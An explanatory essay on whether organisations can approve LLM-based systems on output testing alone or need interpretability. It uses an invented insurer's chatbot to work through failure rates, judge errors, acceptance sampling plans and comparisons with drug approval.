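# Output testing and interpretability as grounds for approving AI systems, and the limits of large-sample testing

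## The approval decision and the two kinds of evidence for it

A large language model is a program that continues text, based on what it has learned from a large body of writing about which words tend to follow which. Companies now use these models to answer customers, summarise documents, write software and handle routine office work. Before a company uses a model for any of these jobs, someone there has to decide whether it is good enough, and needs grounds for that decision.

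Approval of an AI system can rest on two kinds of evidence. Output-based testing judges a system by its outputs on a sample of inputs, without using knowledge of its internals. The tester sends in a few thousand requests, reads the answers and counts the bad ones. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain why the model produces the outputs it does. In practice, approval relies mostly on testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes access to outputs alone as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Whether such access provides enough evidence to justify approval depends on the system's job and how much harm a mistake would do.

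### What an organisation approves

AI models are rarely put into service on their own. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model sits inside a loop of ordinary software. The system also includes standing instructions (the prompt), a memory, a search function that fetches documents, tools for looking things up or taking actions, and guardrails that block or redirect some outputs. A change to any of these can change what the customer sees, even if the model stays the same. Approval therefore applies to the whole system, for a stated use.

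Pinacho-Davidson (2026) draws the same boundary in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, based on the difference between severity and risk. Severity is a property of the model's general behaviour, such as a tendency to produce harmful content or to give way under manipulation. Risk arises only when that behaviour is combined with particular users, data and procedures. A tendency to overstate what a policy covers is equally severe in a tool that writes practice questions for trainees and in one that answers policyholders, but only the second can cost the company money.

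Take an invented insurer whose assistant answers 1 million customer requests a year. The insurer rents the model from an outside supplier and adds a prompt, a search tool for policy documents, a lookup tool for the customer's own contract and a filter on replies. Employees check every payment before money moves. The assistant makes two kinds of error:

- A common error occurs in 1% of requests and costs $20 each time. The assistant names the wrong form, say, and an employee has to sort things out by phone.
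- A rare error occurs in 1 of 200,000 requests and costs $1 million each time. The assistant might confirm to a business customer that its policy covers a warehouse against flood when it does not, and the insurer ends up paying for the flood.

Before launch the insurer knows neither rate.

The human check is part of what the insurer approves. If the insurer later drops the check to save on staff, the approval no longer holds, even though the model has not changed, because errors that an employee used to correct in a few minutes now cost money.

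The set-up is plausible. The EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two thirds already used generative AI, though mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. Customer-facing applications such as chatbots made up 36% of reported uses. The insurers named inaccurate outputs as the top risk and relied heavily on outside suppliers for their models.

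### How a model turns a request into an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is a setting called temperature. Software called the decoder then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

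Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which a customer wants a refund. The model has four possible next tokens, each standing for a different action, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of each token depends on the temperature.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
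| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it towards the unlikely ones, so a flat denial goes from rare to about one time in thirteen. At a temperature of zero, the decoder normally takes the highest-scoring token. That makes answers steadier but not necessarily right. If that token opens a wrong answer, the customer gets the wrong answer every time.

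Each token a model generates becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one, so an unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer. In a system with tools, it can also lead to a different action, such as an escalation instead of a lookup. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. With the model and settings fixed, a request therefore yields a probability distribution over whole outputs, and the customer receives one draw from it.

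Nobody can write that distribution out in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so a tester has to draw samples and infer the rest.

Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove the variation either. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent an open model from the Qwen3 family the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens; at the next one, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The answers varied because a server processes requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order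 can give a slightly different sum, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. When the researchers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A company that rents its model has no such control over the servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the token probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" over two weeks and found that they varied between identical requests. Developers are also losing the temperature setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove it whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit it in all cases. An insurer building on one of these models therefore has to test the distribution of outputs that the supplier serves. The insurer's own system adds more variation,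 because a customer's record or a policy document may change between two identical questions.

### Failures, failure rates and judges

A failure is an output that is unacceptable for the stated use. Outputs here include actions as well as text, so a refund to the wrong account is a failure even if the message sent with it is faultless. The failure rate is the probability that a request drawn from a stated population results in a failure.

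That probability depends on two chance events, which request comes in and which answer the model samples. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) isolate the second by fixing one prompt and asking how probable a harmful answer to it is. This is the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed input produces a given unwanted behaviour when the model answers it afresh. The failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all requests, weighted by how often each request occurs.

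Very different systems can therefore share a failure rate. Suppose that 2% of requests concern flood cover, and that one assistant has a 1 in 50 chance of getting each of these wrong but never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Another assistant might fail every time on 1 request in 2,500 and never on the rest. A tester who asks the first assistant the same flood question a few hundred times will very probably see it fail. Repeating a question to the second assistant will reveal a failure only if the question is one it always gets wrong.

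The rate also depends on the sampling settings. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four to the same prompt at temperature 1.0. The rate depends on the users too, because people who are trying to break a system will draw out answers that ordinary customers never see. Pinacho-Davidson would rate a dangerous answer as more serious when it appears in ordinary conversation than when it takes deliberate manipulation to produce, since an answer that appears in ordinary conversation can reach people who did nothing to provoke it.

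The judge is the person, program or model that labels each output acceptable or not. Nazeri and colleagues allow it to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and they take its verdicts as given in their mathematics. Real judges make mistakes, so a test strictly measures how often the judge objects. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, recommends that developers compare a model judge's scores with human labels on a representative sample, repeat the comparison whenever the supplier updates the model, and never let a model judge itself. It recommends using model judges for screening, but not as the final certifier of high-stakes decisions.

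This matters most to the insurer for the rare error, a false confirmation of flood cover. Such a reply is likely to be fluent, polite and to the point, so a judge that reads it without the customer's contract cannot tell that it is wrong. With that judge, a test ten times as large would pass ten times as many false confirmations. It makes sense for the insurer to set an acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for which test results lead to approval, only if the judge can recognise both errors.

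### Looking inside, and asking the model

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its inputs and outputs. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and they are the same for every request. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a particular request to produce its token scores.

Papers differ in how they classify access that falls between seeing only the outputs ("black-box" access) and full white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities and some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same word for access to the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of tool use but not the weights. Its standard case is a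 business that deploys another company's model. The insurer has the same kind of access, so it can examine the records around the model but not the model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) instead divides access into successive levels, starting with the output, then the scores behind it, then the activations of each layer from the last back to the first.

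Interpretability requires access to a model's internals, but access alone does not explain the model's behavior. A company that downloads a model with published weights has every number in it, but may still not know why it confirms flood cover for the wrong warehouse. Some writers also use the term "white-box models", which McGrath and Jonker, in *What is AI interpretability?*, apply to simple systems such as decision trees, whose logic a person can follow by reading it. Having a language model's weights does not make it a white-box model in this sense. Deciding how much understanding is enough is a separate problem.

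A developer can also ask the model why it did something, and OpenAI's guide suggests something close to this. If an instruction file causes the model to pause or leave work unfinished, the developer can have it name the file, quote the line and explain how the line applies. Anyone can open the file and check that the line is there, but it is harder to check whether the line caused the pause. The model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, and the explanation can be plausible, and even correct about the file, without describing the computation that led to the pause.

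Suppose the insurer's assistant turns down a claim for water damage and, when the customer asks why, cites clause 7 of the policy. An employee can confirm that clause 7 excludes such damage, but the assistant's explanation is itself an output, and the word "basement" in the claim may have been enough to produce the refusal. In that case, the assistant would have refused even a customer whose policy has no such clause. The insurer could test this from outside by deleting the clause from the document and resubmitting the claim several times, because answers vary. Someone with white-box access could look for the activations that drove the refusal and alter them to see whether the refusal goes away. Either experiment would give evidence about the computation that produced the refusal.

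Much the same applies to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that it can reveal capabilities and risks that final answers do not show, so it is worth reading. But it is still text the model generates, so *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* groups it with outputs rather than internals. Customers also may not see all of it. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic either hides the reasoning or returns a summary.

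### Which evidence, for which stakes

Pinacho-Davidson holds that the depth of an evaluation should match the potential impact of the application, and finds the same principle in the EU's AI Act. The principle is hard to object to, but it doesn't specify what a deeper evaluation consists of. It could mean a larger sample, a better judge, an examination of the system's internals, or some combination of these.

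The right mixture of evidence probably depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, data and computing power. More data and computing power helped more than seeing the model's internals when the auditor was measuring whether it treats two groups differently. Access mattered more for catching a developer who passes off false responses as the model's own, and for detecting lies in a language model's replies. The insurer's task is different from all three, but the results make it doubtful that either kind of evidence is always better.

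The insurer's $20 error is frequent enough to turn up in a test of modest size, and the insurer can estimate its rate without knowing how the model works. The $1 million error may well not turn up. If it doesn't, the insurer has to decide how much reassurance it can take from the test, and whether examining the inside of the model could provide more.

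## Why organisations approve on outputs

The insurer's position is common. Teams that build on language models mostly rent them, test the outputs and launch without knowing how the model works. Some of their reasons for launching this way are relevant to whether the system is good enough, but others, such as a deadline, would apply equally to a system that wasn't.

### How teams evaluate in practice

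In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are systems in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and ran a 47-question online survey. The survey drew 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. When asked how they evaluate these systems, 74% of respondents named checks by people, 52% a model acting as judge and 42% rule-based checks. Respondents could name several methods, and 39% combined a model judge with human checks.

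Every question was optional and only 31 people answered this one, so 74% means 23 respondents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 57% to 86%. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks and through events and courses for people who build agents. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

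Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a prepared set of tasks with expected answers. They relied instead on A/B tests (giving two versions to different users and comparing the results), user feedback and monitoring after launch. The other five built their own test sets, one of them from scratch with expert-labelled answers. Every team that used a model to judge responses also had people review some of them. The model scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

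Much of this human checking happens after approval. In several of the systems, the agent proposes an action and an expert decides whether to carry it out, and 68% of the surveyed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The 74% therefore covers both grading outputs during development and checking individual outputs in use. A check in use can catch an error that no test sample contained, but only if it covers the output where the error appears. The insurer's employees check payments, but the false confirmation of flood cover goes out as a chat reply, and the customer relies on it long before anyone makes a claim.

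Feedback from real use can also be slow. One interviewed team had built agents that help clinicians get approval from health insurers. The team learned of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 17 had little confidence that a model update would improve their product.

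Even teams that collect results may not know what to do with them. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the first half of 2025. Most used their models through an API, a connection to the supplier's servers that returns only what the supplier chooses to show. Twelve began with what they called vibe checks, informally trying things out to see whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected user feedback and 13 tried automated tests. None of the ten evaluation activities the study catalogued involves looking at a model's internals.

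Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the gap in the paper's title. Sometimes the feedback was too vague. A tester found one chatbot patronising, and the team could not tell whether to change the tone of the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. In other cases the score was precise but the cause was unclear, because the prompt, the search function, the temperature and the model all interact. One practitioner got no answer after asking colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (how far an answer rests on the retrieved documents) and whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores. Another described how colleagues react to problems that surface late: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

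Some of these difficulties matter more to approval than others. A team can refuse to launch a system because of a bad score even if it cannot trace the score to its cause. But if it has never decided what a bad score would lead to, it has no approval test, however much data it collects. Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose good behaviour nobody has yet defined. Vibe checks seem hard to replace as a way of finding out what to test, but they are weak grounds for approval because the person doing the check can decide afterwards what counts as a pass.

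Lack of money or skill doesn't fully explain this. An earlier study, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, found that even at Microsoft, manual testing took up 76.6% of the studied teams' evaluation effort and only 36.3% of the teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### The argument for judging by outputs

What teams do out of habit also has a serious defence. It rests on five claims:

- Approval concerns what the system does.
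- A tester can measure what it does on a sample.
- Nobody can yet read a large model's internals well enough to rely on them, and most buyers cannot see them anyway.
- Testing is cheaper than inspection, and outsiders can audit it more easily.
- Other fields accept things whose mechanism is unknown once tests show that they work.

It seems almost obvious that approval concerns behaviour, since a false reply harms a policyholder whatever computation produced it. Approval also covers the whole system, so someone who understood every weight in the model would still have to find out what the surrounding software does with it. When Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on their set of workplace tasks, it scored 64.41 out of 100 inside one agent product and 53.45 inside another.

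But approval concerns how a system will behave on requests that nobody has tried, where the reasons for its past behaviour matter. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, retell a well-known example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It was accurate on photographs like those in the test, but would fail on a wolf standing in grass. A classifier that had learned the shape of the animal could get the same score, so the score would give no reason to prefer it.

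The law occasionally requires the reasons for a decision to be acceptable too. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must identify the main factors behind the refusal, even when the refusal is accurate.

The claim that a sample can measure behaviour has its most rigorous defence in *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022), which argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI system. Shen begins with a contract, a statement of what the user trusts the system to do. It names a population of inputs, one or more tasks that measure behaviour on them, and a rule that turns the measurements into success or failure. How far the system deserves trust is then a probability:

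P(S = 1 | B)

Here S = 1 means the system fulfils the contract, and B is all the evidence about its behaviour. This evidence may come from running the model, facts about its design and training, or studying its internals.

Shen then arranges access to a model as a ladder. On the bottom step, people do not know that the model exists. On the second, they have seen some inputs and outputs, and on the third, they can run the model at will. On the top step, they can also see how it reaches its decisions. The contract is about behaviour, which a person who can run the model at will can measure on any task and any data. The third step is therefore sufficient for evaluating trust, and the top step is not necessary.

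Shen also argues that understanding a model's internals is not enough by itself once the model or its task becomes complicated. Programmers test software even when they have read every line of it, and computer scientists have shown that some questions about a program can be answered only by running it. Shen allows that inspection could be enough for a simple model with a simple task.

This proof depends largely on its definitions. "At will" puts no limit on the number of runs, and Shen concedes that in practice the effort can be enormous. The proof also relies on treating the model as a function that always gives the same output for the same input, with any randomness counted as part of the input. A company that rents its model cannot hold the randomness fixed, and the supplier may replace the model. The insurer can therefore only run a changing system a limited number of times.

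If the insurer tested 5,000 representative requests, the sample would contain about 50 common errors, enough for a fair estimate of their rate. It would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of containing even one rare error. At the rates in the example, the common error costs the insurer $200,000 a year on average and the rare error costs $5 million, so the test would reliably measure only the error that accounts for about 4% of the expected loss.

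Shen concedes that inspecting a model can require little or no data and is especially good at exposing failures. One analysis found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon. From that finding alone, a developer can predict that the model will struggle with chocolate sauce when there is no spoon in the picture. It is much harder to infer success, because even dozens of signs that a model has learned the right things do not establish that it will perform well. Inspection can therefore be useful without being necessary, particularly to an insurer that would refuse approval on learning of a single flaw as bad as the flood error.

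### Access, cost and audit

The claim that a model's internals are unreadable combines a scientific limit with a contractual one. Nobody can yet fully trace how a large model arrives at an answer, and suppliers keep their weights private. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models of this kind. Either limit would stop the insurer from basing its approval on a complete account of the model, but suppliers can address the contractual one by inspecting their own models, or letting an auditor do so, and sharing the findings. As the spoon example shows, an inspection can find a disqualifying flaw without explaining the rest of the model.

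A better argument for not examining a system's internals is that a bad explanation can do more damage than none. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box, even when the transparent one performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) collects similar findings, including cases where an explanation raised people's trust in a wrong recommendation. These results are strong evidence against showing users explanations to reassure them, but much weaker evidence against using explanations to look for faults, because a developer who suspects a fault can check for it by constructing inputs that should trigger it.

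The legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want validation to become a central part of AI regulation. By validation they mean making sure that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They consider it more practical than explanation and easier to apply at scale, because it deals with outcomes and works on systems whose complexity makes them too expensive to explain. Regulators can also check the results, since an outside auditor can rerun a test and compare the result with a limit without learning how the model works. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against thresholds that developers set beforehand.

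To show what is at stake, they sort systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Reliable and understood, though often limited to simpler models or low stakes | Reliable but not understood, as with many deep-learning systems |
| **Not valid** | Understood but provisional, suitable for trials and development | Neither reliable nor understood, and the most dangerous |

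If those are the choices, a reliable system that nobody can explain is clearly better than an explainable one that gives wrong answers. But to use the table, someone must first establish which row a system belongs in. The insurer's assistant is opaque, and its validity depends on a rare error that the insurer's test will probably miss. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel do not claim to have solved this, and they list how far anyone can assess validity in changing systems as a question that needs further research.

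Their proposal also requires more than most of the surveyed teams do. It includes validation both before and after deployment, so it does not support testing once before launch and then stopping. It includes third-party audits, liability for failures and human oversight in sensitive uses. It would require developers to invest in explainability wherever the costs are reasonable and the benefits significant, and it warns against using validation as an excuse for opacity.

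Whether testing is cheap depends on what it is meant to find. Suppose an expert needs three minutes to compare a reply with the customer's contract. Checking 5,000 replies would take 250 hours, which an insurer can afford. Finding about five rare errors would require checking a million replies, which would take 50,000 hours. A model judge with access to the contracts would cost far less, provided that it can detect false confirmations.

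### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though why it works remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. He argued that medical knowledge has many gaps, that what matters most to patients is that a treatment works, and that choosing a less accurate model only because people can understand it will harm patients. He called a blanket preference for such models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance of benefits that make up for the lost accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise and respond to his argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

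The history of surgery offers some support for approving systems on their outputs. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they held a plausible but mistaken theory of how the disease spreads. Controlled trials eventually showed that patients did as well with smaller operations.

According to *The Allure of Simplicity*, the reasoning behind this view is that medicine should be consistent and hold machine-learning models to the same standard of evidence as its other interventions. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) likewise argues that people can be justified in believing a reliable algorithm's results even if the algorithm is not transparent.

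Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against a complete ban on opaque systems, but they deny that it justifies putting accuracy first in every case. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it sensibly, and experts tend to reject advice from systems they find opaque, even when following it would produce better results. A less accurate system that doctors understand might therefore do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and argues that simple models often match complex ones on structured data such as medical records.

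The point about doctors is sound, but it supports better testing at least as much as it supports interpretability. If the outcome depends on how people respond to the system, the test should be of people using it. Rudin's objection has less force against language models, since no decision tree can hold a conversation about an insurance claim. It does apply to narrower questions within that conversation. For example, an ordinary database lookup may be able to settle whether a policy covers flood damage at a particular address.

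Other replies concern the drugs themselves. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even an unchanging algorithm can become unreliable when the world changes. They imagine one that correctly rates cancers as more dangerous in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory shuts five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep rating those cancers as more dangerous, and some patients may have unnecessary operations. An organisation that rents a language model has to expect both kinds of change. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models running because newer ones broke their workflows.

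Medical devices are a weaker precedent than drugs. Shen mentions pacemakers and electrocardiogram machines, which doctors and patients trust without knowing how they work. But the engineers of these devices do know, and users can rely on their understanding. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so aspirin in 1950 is a closer parallel.

Comparing AI systems to drugs also implies an obligation to test them in similar ways. A new drug normally reaches the market only after controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to receive it or not and then compare the outcomes. Some medical AI has been tested this way. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* describes a trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme to have their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The two groups had similar rates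 of cancer detection, and the AI greatly reduced the readers' workload. The result reveals little about how the system recognises a tumour, but a hospital may not need to know that to decide whether to use it for screening.

*Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021) found that researchers had carried out only a few trials like this by then. In one, a system that had scored well in development was less accurate in the clinic than senior consultants, and the trial did not reproduce an advantage that an earlier study had reported for AI.

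For language models in business, the nearest equivalent is the A/B test, which can also assign people at random but doesn't measure the outcome that matters. If a model wrongly tells a business customer that its warehouse is insured against flooding, the customer will probably rate the answer highly and may not discover the mistake until there is a flood.

Drug regulators face the same problem as the insurer. A trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that strikes 1 in 100,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after a drug is on sale, and sometimes they withdraw it. This monitoring finds rare harms only after they happen. The insurer could do the same, but it would face an average of five rare errors a year, each costing $1 million, and some reports would arrive years after the reply that caused the error. Cheaper forms of monitoring, such as having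 employees review a share of the replies about coverage, would catch some errors sooner. Without any monitoring, an argument for approval based on aspirin omits half of the procedure that drug regulators follow.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

A reason justifies approving a system on its outputs if it makes a passed test better evidence of good behaviour in use, or if it shows that further evidence is not worth gathering. By that standard, the first two claims in the argument give considerable support to approval on outputs. Measuring outputs gives the most direct evidence of errors that are frequent, recognisable and present in the test sample, and knowing the mechanism would add little to an estimate of their rate.

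Cost can also justify approving a system on its outputs, provided the organisation compares the cost of investigating each error with the losses that could be prevented. The insurer's common error costs $200,000 a year, so it would be foolish to spend a million dollars on learning more about it. The same sum could be well spent on the rare error, because preventing a single case a year would cover it.

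If nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough, output tests may be the best evidence available, and it makes sense to prefer them. But the best available evidence can still be too weak for a particular use, in which case a buyer can decline that use or narrow it.

Deadlines explain why organisations approve AI systems on outputs, but they don't justify it, because a launch date has no effect on the failure rate. The same is true of lack of access to a model's internals, which often results from the organisation's own choice. Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews had tried several models and picked the strongest they could get, and the strongest were closed. That may well have been the right purchase, but it leaves the buyer knowing less about the model, and output tests are no more informative when the buyer has no alternative.

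Liability may also discourage organisations from inspecting how their AI systems work. Yoon and colleagues imagine two doctors whose patients are harmed by the same faulty AI advice. One could follow the system's reasoning and went ahead despite the fault in it, while the other could not see how the system worked. They conclude that the doctor who could see the fault is more to blame. If courts reason the same way about companies, an insurer that inspects its AI assistant and launches it anyway takes on a legal risk that an insurer with only a test report avoids. This could help explain why organisations do not ask for more than test results, although avoiding liability in this way does not protect their customers.

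Many of the interviewed teams dealt with what they could not measure by restricting the system. They let agents read data but not change it, or required a person's approval at critical steps. The insurer could similarly have an employee, or a lookup in the contract database, answer every question about whether a policy covers a loss. This would make the assistant less useful, but as long as it reliably recognised such questions and passed them on, its approval would no longer depend on finding an error that occurs once in 200,000 requests.

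## How acceptance criteria for a distribution of outputs work

If the insurer lets its assistant answer questions about cover, it needs an acceptance criterion. Factories have used such criteria for about a century. The mathematics applies to language models almost unchanged, but it depends on assumptions that language models and their testers often violate.

### Acceptance sampling

In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to judge a large delivery of parts without checking every part. In their method, which became known as acceptance sampling, an inspector picks n parts at random and accepts the delivery if at most c of them are defective.

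To apply it to the assistant, a tester draws n requests at random, takes one reply to each and counts the failures. If the failure rate is p and the replies are independent, the probability that the system passes is

P(accept) = Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each term is the probability of exactly k failures, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n replies fail. The requests can differ in difficulty, because p is the probability of failure averaged over all the requests the tester might draw.

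The table gives the chance of passing under three such plans.

| True failure rate | 500 replies, at most 5 failures | 500 replies, at most 2 failures | 2,000 replies, at most 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 54% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 62% | 12% | 56% |
| 1.5% | 24% | 2% | 3% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

Each column, plotted against the failure rate, is that plan's operating characteristic curve. The curve starts near 100% for very good systems and falls towards zero for bad ones.

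A plan can lead to two errors, rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. Say the insurer regards a failure rate of 0.5% as good and 2% as bad. The first plan then rejects a good system 4% of the time and accepts a bad one 7% of the time. Lowering the limit to two failures nearly eliminates wrong acceptances, but the plan then rejects a good system 46% of the time. To reduce both errors at once, the insurer has to test more replies, as in the third plan. The insurer also has to choose which rates count as good and bad, because statistics cannot determine that.

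The insurer's assistant fails about 1% of the time, almost entirely through its $20 error, so the first plan has a 62% chance of approving it. Roughly even odds are to be expected for a system halfway between good and bad. The million-dollar error has almost no influence on the outcome, because it has only a 1 in 400 chance of appearing among 500 requests, and if it did appear, the rule would count it as one of the five permitted failures.

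Unlike an assistant's future replies, a delivery of factory parts already exists when the inspector samples it. If the sample is bad, the buyer can check the remaining parts and throw out the defective ones. Test results for the assistant are evidence about its future replies only if neither the system nor the requests change much after approval.

### Other criteria for language models

Counting failures is only one way to summarise a sample. Teams can choose among several others, each of which discards different information.

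| Criterion | Example of a rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Mean quality of at least 4.5 out of 5 | How bad the worst replies are |
| Upper confidence bound on the failure rate | 95% bound below 2% | What each failure costs |
| Percentile of scores | At least 99% of replies score 3 or more | How bad the remaining 1% are |
| No worse than the previous version | Failure rate at most 0.2 points higher | Whether the previous version was good enough |
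| Separate thresholds by category | At most 1% failures on each type of request | Weak spots that cut across the categories |
| Success on every one of k tries | Eight acceptable answers out of eight to each request | How often customers make each request |
| Limit on expected or tail loss | Average cost below $1 per request | Costly errors that did not occur in the sample |

**Averages.** *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The insurer would have a similar problem with an average quality score. If a false confirmation of flood cover scored 1 out of 5 and every other reply scored 5, the false confirmations would lower the average by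 0.00002 points.

**Confidence bounds.** Requiring a confidence bound reduces the risk of accepting a bad system because of a lucky sample. Suppose the insurer requires the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to be below 2%. Under the standard exact method, a system tested on 500 replies meets this requirement if it has at most four failures, because a system that fails 2% of the time would do that well only about 3% of the time. If five failures were permitted, such a system would pass about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The requirement is therefore equivalent to a sampling plan with c chosen to limit wrong acceptances.

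The bound accounts only for sampling error, and it depends on how the tester defined failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) defines a failure as any answer that the judge does not label safe and coherent, so gibberish counts the same as harmful instructions. That may be reasonable for comparing models, but a buyer would want to know whether a model's failures were gibberish or harmful instructions.

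**Percentiles** work well for common bad experiences, such as the slowest or least helpful 5% of replies, but are useless for the insurer's rare error. The cost of a request at the 99.999th percentile is still $20, because the million-dollar errors make up only the top 0.0005% of requests.

An acceptance criterion can compare a new version's failure rate with the previous version's, which is convenient when nobody can say what rate would be acceptable. Suppose the old version fails in 5 of 500 replies and the new one in 10. Even if the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. A team that approves any new version unless it is significantly worse would therefore approve this one, although its failure rate may have doubled. It is safer to require evidence that the new version is worse by no more than a stated margin.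 Even then, small increases can add up over successive updates. Ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points would raise a system's failure rate from 1% to 3%.

The same criterion can use human staff as the baseline. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the system must match the average person or the best one, and that the answer depends on how the system is used. They would expect a melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups to do better than dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate.

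**Categories.** Separate thresholds for each category let the insurer be strict about flood cover and lenient about opening hours. But with 20 categories and the 500-reply plan in each, the insurer would need 10,000 replies, and a system with a failure rate of 0.5% in every category would pass all 20 tests only 43% of the time. The insurer could allow for this when setting the limits. Combinations of categories are harder to allow for, because a system can do well on flood questions overall and on questions from business customers overall but badly on flood questions from business customers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in medicine, where a test set may have the right proportions of each sex and each ethnic group but still be unrepresentative of some combination of the two.

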